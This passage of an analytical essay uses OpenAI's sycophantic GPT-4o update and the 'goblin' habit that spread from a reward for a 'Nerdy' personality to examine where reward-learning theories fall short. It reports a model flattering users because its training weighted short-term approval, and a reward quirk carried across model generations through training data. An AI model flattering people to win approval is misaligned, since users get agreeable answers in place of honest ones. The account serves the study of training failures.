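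The case also differs from the usual pattern of over-optimisation, in which a learned reward rises while people's judgements get worse. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Under a theory that defines the ideal model by people's immediate choices, as *Beyond RLHF* does, such a model would count as a success if those choices favoured flattery.

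In 2026, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward used to train its optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. A feedback loop during training spread the habit to other personalities.

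A theory that treats each prompt as a separate problem would not predict this spread. The instruction to be nerdy is part of the prompt, so a reward given only under that instruction should leave the optimum for other prompts unchanged. In real models, behavior can spread because prompts share parameters and because outputs can become training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the training data, which suggests that the reuse of outputs as training data mattered.

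OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality but had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The theories take the reference model as given, so they don't cover habits that pass from one generation of models to the next through training data.
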